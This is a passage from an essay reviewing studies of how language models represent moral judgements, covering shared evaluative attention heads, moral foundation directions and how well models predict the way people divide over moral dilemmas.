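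To estimate how much the ratios might have differed with other phrases, Liga and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from their pairs, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratio each time. The middle 97.5% of the results ran from 0.92 to 1.07 with "morally" and from 0.84 to 0.96 without it. They had decided beforehand that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would be too close to 1 to count the heads as specific to morality. Both intervals fall inside that range, so the result is evidence that the shares are similar, not just a failure to find a difference. The second interval also excludes 1, so without "morally" the ten heads play a slightly smaller part in moral verdicts than in the others.

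These intervals account for the choice of phrases but not of models. Results for single models are also less certain. Their ratios ran from 0.70 to 1.22, and only eight of the 14 models had intervals entirely inside the range with "morally", and only five without it.

The models' preferences depend partly on these heads. When the prompt contained "morally", removing the ten heads reduced a model's preference for the better version by about 23% in moral pairs and 28% in pairs for the other standards. Removing ten random heads reduced it by about 1%. The result also held for 400 sentences written by other researchers, such as "I smothered the crying baby in my arms", where removing the ten heads reduced the measured difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37 to 39%.

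The heads contribute even when nobody has done anything right or wrong. Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for as large a share of the effect on these pairs as on those about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Their share was somewhat smaller for pairs about things, such as the harvest.

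The researchers read every verdict from words like "good" and "wrong", which English uses for all of these standards, so the ten heads might mainly help a model choose such words. To check this, Liga and colleagues showed each model both versions of a pair as options A and B and had it pick one. In this test, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in seven for the other pairs. So in about half of the models, the shared heads may have more to do with evaluative language than with preferring one act to another.

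### Why neutral comparisons mislead

Most earlier researchers looked for moral components by comparing moral text with neutral text. When Liga and colleagues did the same with Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of its 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral prompts. Morality may not explain this difference, because the neutral prompts also ended differently and called for different answers. When the researchers compared the moral prompts with prompts about other standards that also ended in "is morally", the average effect of a head was only 1.03 times as large on the moral prompts, compared with 2.25 times when they used the neutral prompts.

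The same mistake is possible with features, which are patterns in the hidden state that a second program learns to pick out. In one layer of this model, 91 features distinguished moral from neutral prompts, with an average activity of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When the researchers swapped the prompts' last words, average activity was 0.096 on neutral prompts that now ended in "morally" and 0.007 on moral prompts that now ended in "typically". The features were mostly detecting the word "morally", and would activate on a phrase about a good harvest if "is morally" came after it.

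This affects how much we can conclude from work such as Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026). For each of six moral foundations (Haidt's original five and liberty), Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones using a model's hidden states. Each classifier gives a direction in the space of hidden states. These directions were about 75 degrees apart on average. Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart, and directions built in the same way for non-moral subjects were close to that. The foundations therefore seem to have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson thinks it is probably moral, but accepts that it could be the emotional charge of the sentences. Comparing the moral sentences with sentences about rudeness or shoddy work would help settle this.

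### Knowing which standard applies

The models in Liga and colleagues' study can tell the standards apart, even though they use the same heads for all of them. The researchers gave each model five worked examples, then had it complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". In 81 to 92% of cases, the models gave the word chosen by the annotators a higher probability than the words for the other four standards, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

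The researchers also wrote 23 sets of near-identical pairs that differed only in who would suffer, for example driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt versus your own. In 84% of the sets, the models gave more probability to moral words when the danger was to someone else, so they are not only recognising topics such as violence or theft.

Information about which standard applies has only a small effect on which version a model prefers. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11%, and preferences on the other pairs fell less or not at all.

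A language model judges mocking a child "wrong" and hacking at a hedge "bad" by much the same process, but it also represents only the first as a moral matter. This resembles Haidt's comparison of morality with taste, and the broader view that moral judgement is one use of a general capacity for evaluation. It doesn't count against Turiel, because his claim is about how children answer questions, not which parts of the brain they use. Nobody asked these models Turiel's kind of question, such as whether mocking the child would be all right if a teacher allowed it.

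This finding is also not evidence about people, and Liga and colleagues take no side in the psychologists' debate. A model learns from text in which people call meals, essays and murders "bad", so it may be efficient for the model to use one process for all three. People could use a separate process for each and still write the same text.

We also do not know whether the leading models work this way. They are far larger, and outside researchers usually cannot examine their internals. The pattern was the same in models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, which gives some reason to expect it in larger ones. However, the researchers gave even the instruction-trained models bare phrases to complete, which is not how people normally use them.

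### Directions for the moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined models of up to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of Haidt's five original foundations, and another set about breaches of social norms. To get a direction for loyalty, for instance, they took a model's average hidden state for the loyalty scenarios and subtracted its average for the other scenarios.

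They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models that had not yet been instruction-trained, every direction separated the posts better than chance, though sometimes only slightly. The models must therefore have learned these distinctions from ordinary text. Adding a direction to a model's hidden state made the model endorse the corresponding foundation more strongly on a questionnaire, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This worked predictably in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

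Yu and colleagues conclude that their findings support moral foundations theory over Gray's view that all moral judgement is about harm, but this claims more than the findings show. They sorted the scenarios into five groups before they began, and their method will find a direction for almost any group of texts with a distinct subject. It could probably find separate directions for burglary, fraud and assault, all of which are harmful. It would be more informative to remove a model's representations of harm and see whether it still rated the actions of the man who had sex with a chicken as wrong.

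The social norms are a better comparison than neutral text, but most of Kirgis's models rated breaches of social norms as hardly wrong at all in the collection of scenarios that Yu and colleagues expanded. A direction that separates cruelty from keeping an old phone may therefore separate serious wrongs from trivial ones rather than moral rules from conventions.

Moral foundations theory also groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match could have occurred by chance one time in ten. The test therefore could not have confirmed the theory, and the negative result is not much evidence against it.

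### When moral content affects other judgements

If a model makes all its evaluations in a similar way, its moral judgements may affect its other judgements. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this by describing 17 actions, from very good to very bad, with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but those of several open models were clearly related. For example, on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about paying for clean water 9.29, and that of an equally correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77.

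The commercial models in the study judged grammar accurately but made a similar mistake about prices. The researchers mentioned a watch or clock in the background of each deed, such as a Casio on a nurse's wrist. GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings correlated at about 0.6 with the real prices, but also at 0.46 with people's moral judgements of the deed. Moral content made Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings less accurate. Their correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 when the researchers reversed the moral direction inside the model.

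Cho and colleagues did not ask people to estimate the prices, and people might also guess that a clock displayed beside a seller of fake cancer drugs was cheap. The interference also ran mainly in one direction, since bad grammar and low prices hardly changed the models' moral ratings. Shared mechanisms alone do not explain this asymmetry. The researchers suggest that training may emphasize morality more than other kinds of value.

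### Emotions in the story

Haidt's account gives feelings a leading role in human judgement. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tests whether emotional language sways language models. Saim and Jiang took 4,678 contested situations from r/AmItheAsshole and added an emotion to each. For example, someone buying a puppy from a breeder instead of a shelter might do so "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

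Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones generally lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, at +1.21 and −1.15 points. It was much smaller in GPT-5.1, at +0.12 and −0.24, and Gemini-3-Flash's ratings fell slightly with both. In a second test, the models compared reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary versus expecting it after cheating on him. Negative emotions reversed Llama-3.1-8B's ranking of the claims in 20% of cases, but GPT-5.1's in only 3%. The small models whose internals researchers most often study may therefore be a poor guide to how easily emotions sway the leading models.

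Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations, and only one person's ratings showed the models' usual pattern. On average, both kinds of emotion raised people's ratings slightly. Saim and Jiang take this difference to show that the models fail to match human judgement. Four people are too few to establish this, especially as they disagreed so much. Negative emotions lowered one person's average rating by 0.26 points and raised another's by 0.85.

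The experiment also differs from those in which psychologists used hypnosis or a foul smell to make the people judging feel disgust. Here the person in the story feels the emotion, which may be a good reason to judge that person differently. Remorse raised the models' ratings although it is unpleasant, and relief lowered them. A human reader might reasonably rate the stories the same way, since remorse suggests that someone knows they did wrong.

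Adding text with no bearing on the case is a cleaner test of whether models separate moral judgements from other evaluations. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant negative text changed the probability of the moral choice by 11.4% on average in Gemma 3 27B, even in clear-cut cases. Neutral and positive text changed it by less than 1%. Telling models to ignore irrelevant material made little difference.

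### Recognising moral language

A model that separates moral from other evaluations should also recognise when someone else is making a moral judgement. Studies disagree on whether models do this. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that models found moral content that human annotators had missed, and that an independent expert agreed with the models in most of the disputed cases checked. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models overlooked moral content unless they were firmly instructed to look for it.

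*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studied a narrower category called moralising, which means using a moral value to support a demand. "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering" is an example, but a report that researchers have collected data on child poverty is not. Five people and five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged 150 German passages. The models called 59% of the passages moralising, compared with 38% for experts on the project and 23 to 24% for student assistants.

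After several rounds of review, the team had labelled 73 of the same 150 passages in the corpus (49%) as moralising. The models were above that figure by about as much as the experts were below it, so the gap between them does not come only from the models over-applying the label. The students had the same instructions as the experts but less experience with the project's definition, which is broader than the everyday idea of moralising.

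Becker and colleagues argue that models rely on surface cues. Part of their evidence is that words such as "should" and "must" were common in passages that people and models agreed were moralising, but this cannot show that models depend on such words more than people do. The models' mistakes are better evidence. Models often called a passage moralising because it contained a word like "duty" or "responsibility", even in a neutral description or a quotation. They also missed passages where the writer only implied a demand, as when someone remarks that women still earn less than men although the constitution guarantees equality, implying that employers should pay them the same.

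## Whether AI systems can model moral disagreement

A language model that recognises a moral question may still be poor at predicting how people will divide over it. It could try to predict which verdict most people will give, what share will give each verdict, which verdict a particular person will give, and what people who disagree will do about the dispute. A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others.

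Suppose 55% of people think the host was wrong to serve steak and 45% think he was not. A model that estimates 95% and 5% identifies the majority view but overstates its share by 40 percentage points. Researchers who check only the majority verdict would count its answer as correct.

A correctly predicted 50/50 split could come from two settled camps or from a crowd of waverers. Suppose 100 people give their verdict in March and again in April. If they belong to two settled camps, all 100 repeat their answer. If each is so torn that they might as well toss a coin, about 50 change it. The group divides roughly 50/50 in both months either way, so telling the two cases apart requires data on individuals. A good argument might win over many waverers, while people in settled camps may not even want to sit near each other.

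### Dilemmas that divide a forum

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models reproduce splits in people's moral judgements. They collected dilemmas posted on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole between July and December 2024. For example, one poster, who had two children, refused to pay for a brother's graduate school despite being able to afford it. Commenters on the forum usually give reasons for their verdicts.

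Models' training data may include posts from this forum, and their judgements tend to favour whoever tells the story. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each dilemma without the forum's jargon. They then asked it three times whether the retelling looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never classified as a forum post. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 each.

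Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. A model's answers can vary because it chooses words partly at random, and the researchers treated its repeated answers as if they came from a crowd. For each dilemma they calculated

error = |share of people who said "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that said "acceptable"|

Among individual models, OpenAI's did best, with an average error of 25 percentage points, while Claude models averaged 28. A council that pooled the answers of different models averaged 22. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a certain age and gender was no more accurate than asking OpenAI's models without that instruction.

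The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed, but their errors grew as agreement fell. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, OpenAI's models were off by about 34 points and the council by about 30. They often gave the same verdict almost every time to a dilemma that had split the forum in half.

Part of this decline follows from arithmetic. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, of two imaginary programs, one that always gives the majority verdict and one that always answers 50/50. The figures assume that dilemmas are spread evenly within each band.

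| Consensus level | Dilemmas | Always gives the majority verdict | Always answers 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 324 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 324 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 324 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 323 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 323 | 5 | 45 |
| All | 1,618 | 25 | 25 |

The first program has every majority verdict and the second has no information about the dilemmas, yet both have an average error of 25 points, the same as OpenAI's models. Any program that gives one verdict with high confidence will do worse as people become more divided, even if it interprets the divisive dilemmas correctly. The decline is therefore better evidence that the models were overconfident than that these dilemmas were harder for them to interpret.

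*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes similar overconfidence among models in research on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save. It reports that larger models matched people's overall preferences but expressed them in an "almost deterministic" way, while people's answers were more graded.

The comparison on the Reddit dilemmas is also flawed because commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings that may have left out details that divided people. Russo and colleagues found that readers of the two versions gave similar answers to questions about the facts (86–92% agreement), but readers can agree on the facts and still judge differently. It is unclear whether the models leaned the same way as the forum. In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported that models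 usually settled on "acceptable" in divided cases and that 63% of comments sided with the poster, but in the final version 63% of comments went against the poster.

### The values in the reasons

Russo and colleagues also compared people's reasons with those the models generated. They used a program to pick out the values in each reason, such as honesty or compassion, and grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all value mentions in their reasons, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the mentions in the models' reasons and 5.5% in people's.

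A second measure, entropy, shows a smaller difference. It is 0 if every reason given for a dilemma appeals to the same value, and 1 if the reasons appeal to all the values equally often. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46, with the widest gap on divisive dilemmas. Some gap is expected, since 32 commenters have had different upbringings.

The researchers then tried to widen the range of values the models used, with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. They counted how often people appealed to each value in dilemmas on a given topic. Before each answer, they drew a few values at random, with common ones more likely to come up, and told the model to judge by those, so one answer might give most weight to honesty and the next to harmony. The average error fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas.

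Random instructions make a model's verdicts more varied, which by itself could reduce the error on divided dilemmas. However, Russo and colleagues also drew profiles from six moral foundations, Haidt's five and liberty, and these did not reduce the error. Random variation alone therefore does not explain the gain. The researchers suggest that the six foundations are too broad to help a model judge everyday quarrels.

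The 5-point error is suspiciously small. With only 32 answers, even a model that answered "acceptable" with exactly the right probability would be off by about 7 points on an evenly split dilemma. In a more reliable test on 300 new dilemmas, the error fell from 24 points to 11.

Most people who ask for advice see only one reply, so the researchers also had a model combine several value profiles into a single explanation. A hundred people found these combined explanations more pluralistic than ordinary ones but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

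### Asking for the split directly

Repeated answers from one model may be a poor substitute for answers from many people. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) compared this method with asking the model directly how people would divide. Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, thinks that all moral judgement is about harm.

Researchers had 727 Americans rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). Four models predicted the average ratings well, with correlations from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. To predict the full distribution of ratings, the researchers either asked a model for its own rating 500 times or asked it once to estimate how people's ratings would be distributed. Asking 500 times was consistently among the worst methods. GPT-5 did best when it estimated what percentage of people would choose each rating,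 either alone or combined with an estimate of the average and spread. The open model Qwen-3-32B did poorly when estimating percentages but better when estimating averages and spreads.

Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B on 36 survey items about family life that people in 32 countries had answered. Direct questions also worked better on these items.

Russo and colleagues asked the models to give their own verdicts, not to estimate the commenters' verdicts. Someone who is sure that a brother should pay his own fees can still predict that many people would disagree, and a model may be able to do the same. Part of the gap that Russo and colleagues found may therefore come from the question they asked. But this explanation needs to be tested on their dilemmas, which are longer and messier than Dillion's scenarios.

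When asked directly how much people's ratings would vary, GPT-5 gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual variation. This was better than GPT-3.5's 0.32 but still far from exact. All four models also made larger errors in estimating the average rating when people disagreed more.

### Predicting one person's verdict

Dillion and colleagues also tried to predict individuals' answers. They told Llama-3.3-70B the age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area of 16,000 people who had taken the family survey, and asked it to answer as each of them. The correlation between the model's answers and the people's real answers was only 0.28.

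Llama's results for India and South Africa show that a model can estimate average answers fairly well and still predict individuals' answers poorly. Its estimates of the average were closer for these two countries than for almost any other, but its predictions for individual Indians and South Africans were among the worst.

A person's earlier moral judgements may predict their later ones better than their age or religion does. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, June 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled by moral foundation. Each tweet had between three and eight annotators, who often disagreed about which foundations it expressed. Researchers usually train one model for everybody. Ren and colleagues instead started with BERT, a small language model much older than their study, and added a layer that learns how each annotator differs from the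 rest.

They tested it on tweets the model had not seen in training. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses labels or applies them wrongly.

| Foundation | One model for everybody | With a layer for each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| Care | 67.4 | 75.1 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 70.0 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 72.9 |
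| Average | 62.6 | 72.8 |

The annotators' disagreements follow patterns, since the extra layer could not have learned from random slips. Some of these patterns are simple. In a second version, the layer learned only how readily each annotator applies each label, and the average score still rose to 66.8. The rest of the gain came from learning how annotators respond to particular kinds of text. Ren and colleagues had no data on the annotators' politics or backgrounds, so they could not find out why the annotators disagreed.

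The annotators identified the moral concerns each tweet expresses, but did not judge whether anyone had acted wrongly. Two people can agree that a tweet appeals to loyalty while only one of them approves of it. The method also needs many labels from each person, so it cannot predict how someone new would label a tweet.

The model's success in predicting individual annotators' labels did not extend to group labels. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to get one label for each tweet, the full version did clearly worse than a model trained directly on group labels. One reason is that most annotators had never labelled tweets on some of the topics, so the model had to predict their labels on those topics without examples.

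In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether four annotators would disagree about which values lie behind an argument. When they predicted each annotator's labels and then looked for differences, the best F1 score was 0.36 out of 1, below the 0.51 achieved by random guessing. A model trained to predict disagreement directly reached 0.80. The comparison somewhat favours the direct method, because the researchers could add paraphrased examples to balance the training data only for that method. Even so, combining predictions about individuals is not yet a reliable way to predict how a group will divide.

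### Mistakes or points of view

In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska used labels from the same 23 annotators and treated the disagreements as mistakes. They assumed that each text either does or does not express a given foundation. Their statistical method estimates the true answer and each annotator's reliability together. Annotators whose labels fit the estimated truth count for more, which in turn changes the estimate.

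Across this collection and two others, Skorski and Landowska found that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators. They estimated that when a foundation was present, people missed it 52.7% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the models. The models were somewhat more likely than people to label a foundation as present when it was not, at 16.1% compared with 10.1%.

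These rates measure errors only if there is a true answer to miss. Suppose three annotators see an appeal to purity in a tweet about clean eating and two do not. Skorski and Landowska's method would probably count the two as having missed it, but Ren and colleagues would try to learn why they read it differently. Both approaches may be partly right, since annotators get tired and careless. But if Ren and colleagues' model can predict much of the disagreement on new tweets, carelessness can't explain all of it. In that case, a model that ranks high on Skorski and Landowska's scale may only be agreeing with the more influential annotators.

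### Averages in America and elsewhere

Models' own moral judgements can differ from those of the people they serve. In November 2025, Kirgis compared models' ratings of wrongdoing with those of a representative sample of Americans. The models ranked the acts in roughly the same order but judged disloyalty, disobedience and degrading acts less harshly than the Americans did, with the largest difference for disloyalty. At nearly every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average.

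This drift does not show that capable models know less about Americans. Kirgis asked the models how wrong each act was, not how wrong Americans would think it, and GPT-5 predicted American averages very well when Dillion and colleagues tested it. Kirgis suspects that the drift comes from training that teaches models to express certain values, but he had no way to test this. He also suggests that the disloyal acts in the stories are often honest ones, and companies train models to value honesty.

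In studies of other countries, researchers usually ask models for estimates. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues had models estimate the moral values of the average person in 48 countries. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the researchers compared the estimates with a survey of 90,802 people, who had rated statements about care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity from 1 to 5.

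GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about these values overall, and underestimated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To test whether English was the problem, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated non-Western people's moral concern. A test in 63 countries, based on a rival theory that defines morality as cooperation, showed the same pattern.

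Dillion and colleagues found a less clear divide between Western and non-Western countries. GPT-4.1's estimates of average answers about family life were least accurate for Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan, while Llama did unusually well on India and South Africa. Differences in sampling may matter. Dillion and colleagues used surveys of representative national samples, while Zewail and colleagues recruited online, where people may be more educated and globally connected than their neighbours, although they adjusted for age and sex. Whether models stereotype a country may also depend on the moral question.

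Zewail and colleagues' study is about differences between countries. A model could estimate Nigeria's average perfectly and still fail to capture what Nigerians argue about among themselves.

### What would count as success

On one view, predicting people's verdicts is enough to model moral disagreement. A researcher planning a survey, or a mediator who wants to know whether a proposal will divide a town, needs an accurate forecast, whether or not the model reaches it the way people reach their verdicts. Dillion and colleagues take roughly this view when they treat a model as a tool for estimating how judgements vary.

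Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, argue that comparing verdicts leaves out the moral grounds for them. Their study, from August 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2. The last two, both from 2025, are newer than the models in the other studies of disagreement described here. People and models judged 500 short cases, such as whether an excuse for neglecting a duty is reasonable. Each model agreed with the majority of human annotators in 88 or 89% of cases.

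In some cases annotators also chose their grounds from ten principles, including harm, justice, respect and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured how far two sets of grounds overlap:

overlap = (principles that both chose) ÷ (principles that at least one chose)

If one annotator names harm and respect, and another names harm and justice, their overlap is one third. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models.

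Machidon and colleagues emphasise that people and models give different grounds. But people also differ a good deal from one another, and a model's grounds overlap with a person's only slightly less than another person's do. The similarity among the models is more striking. Russo and colleagues found something similar on Reddit, where models repeatedly drew on a few values. A model may therefore be a passable substitute for one annotator but a bad one for a group.

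Machidon and colleagues worry that a model that judges on different grounds from people may go wrong in new cases. Both sides can test this, since it is a question about prediction. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 scenarios to change their meaning, and the models' ratings then matched people's less well. Dillion and colleagues reply that some of the new versions made little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. When they adjusted for how confusing people found the scenarios and how much people disagreed about them, the drop in accuracy shrank to about 40% of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. However, 30 pairs are too few to rule out a real drop. Dillion and colleagues also tested models on 72 rewritten scenarios of their own, which people found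 clearer, and the models' errors were not reliably larger than on the originals.

Reasoning may also help models predict people's moral judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2022 study by Jin and colleagues of cases where people might accept breaking a rule. Models predicted people's judgements better when the researchers led the models through the reasoning step by step than when they only asked for an answer.

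Better forecasts would not settle the whole dispute. Someone who asks whether she should pay for her brother's studies wants reasons that she can examine and reject. If a model outputs only a prediction that 62% of people would side with her, she learns what other people think, but this does not help her decide whether they are right.

### If people's reasons come after their verdicts

Haidt argues that people mostly come up with reasons for a moral judgement after they have made it. Applying this view to language models extends his account beyond what he claimed.

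Models learn from what people write, which includes many of these reasons. If Haidt is right, a model can learn from this text which reasons go with which verdicts in public argument, but much less about what produced the verdicts. That might be enough to predict both the verdicts and the reasons. A model does not need to feel disgust to learn that people condemn Julie and Mark and then mention inbreeding. *Moral Mimicry* (2022) reports that language models produce moral rationalisations suited to a given political identity. This is close to the role Haidt gives reasoning when he compares it to a press secretary.

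It would also be unfair to fault a model because its stated reasons did not produce its verdict, if people's reasons usually don't produce theirs either. Machidon and colleagues treat a model's reasons as something it expresses, not as evidence of how it works. But the reasons would still matter for disagreement, because in Haidt's account they are one way people change each other's minds. A system that keeps appealing to autonomy could therefore affect what its users find persuasive.

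Text would be a worse guide to reactions that people seldom write down. Commenters on Reddit explain why a man was wrong to leave his friend in the dark, but they rarely report that they would now sit further away from him. If moral intuitions appear mainly in such behaviour, models trained on text could handle moral arguments well but still be poor at predicting how a quarrel ends.

Dynamic Moral Profiling does not show that Haidt is wrong. The values in people's reasons helped to reproduce their verdicts, but this would happen whether the values led people to their verdicts or the verdicts led them to name the values. If Haidt is wrong and reasoning often shapes verdicts, as Malle and Robbins say recent evidence suggests, then models can learn more from the text.

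### Preferences that mix morals with tastes

Developers also train chatbots on preferences. In the standard method, people compare two replies and pick the better one. A program learns to score replies so that the scores predict these choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The usual formula has the same form as the one for the severity of wrongs in YouGov's comparisons:

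log(odds that people prefer reply A to reply B) = score of A − score of B

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the difference in scores is about 0.41, whether they like A's friendlier tone or object that B helps a man track his former girlfriend. Because the data record moral judgements and tastes in the same way, they don't show whether the other 40% think the majority is mistaken or merely like a different style.

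A single score also lets strengths outweigh any fault, so a reply with a small moral fault could score higher than a blameless one if it were charming enough. People with sacred values refuse this kind of trade.

However, a model does not have to learn the distinction from preference data. The models that Liga and colleagues studied had learned much from ordinary text, and they could usually identify whether a phrase concerned morality, manners or taste. Developers can also ask people to judge replies by one standard at a time, much as Van Bavel's students rated the same actions for morality and for usefulness. Or they can train a model on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, which Machidon and colleagues regard as a step towards stating moral standards explicitly.

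This reply is only partly convincing. In Liga and colleagues' experiments, information about which standard applied had little effect on which act the models preferred. A chatbot might correctly classify stalking as a moral matter and still have learned to weigh it against friendliness. Asking separate questions would make the data clearer, but if developers then average the answers, they still lose the record of who disagreed with whom.

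### Comparing moral disputes with other disputes

None of these studies compares how well models predict moral disputes and disputes about facts or taste. Kirgis comes closest, because his scenarios include harmless breaches of social norms, but he measured how wrong the models rated the scenarios, not how well they predicted people's disagreement about them. The "moral gap" that Russo and colleagues found may therefore not be specific to morality. A model that always gives the same verdict on a divisive family quarrel may be just as one-sided about a film that half the audience hated.

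To test whether AI systems find moral disagreement harder to model than other disagreement, researchers could collect moral dilemmas, factual questions and films that divide people to the same degree, say 60/40, and ask models to estimate each split. They would need to match the items for length and familiarity, and draw respondents from the same population. If the models' errors were larger for the moral dilemmas, something about morality would be making them harder to predict. If the errors were the same size, the models would have a general problem with disagreement.

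The studies also don't measure how people act on a disagreement. A town might divide 60/40 over both a new bypass and an abortion clinic, and predicting both splits perfectly would not show which dispute would end friendships. Researchers could test whether models can predict such reactions by giving them the kind of information that Skitka's group collected before the Supreme Court ruled on assisted suicide, including each person's moral conviction, and having them predict who would accept a ruling. The test would need a new ruling, because reactions to the old one may be in a model's training data.
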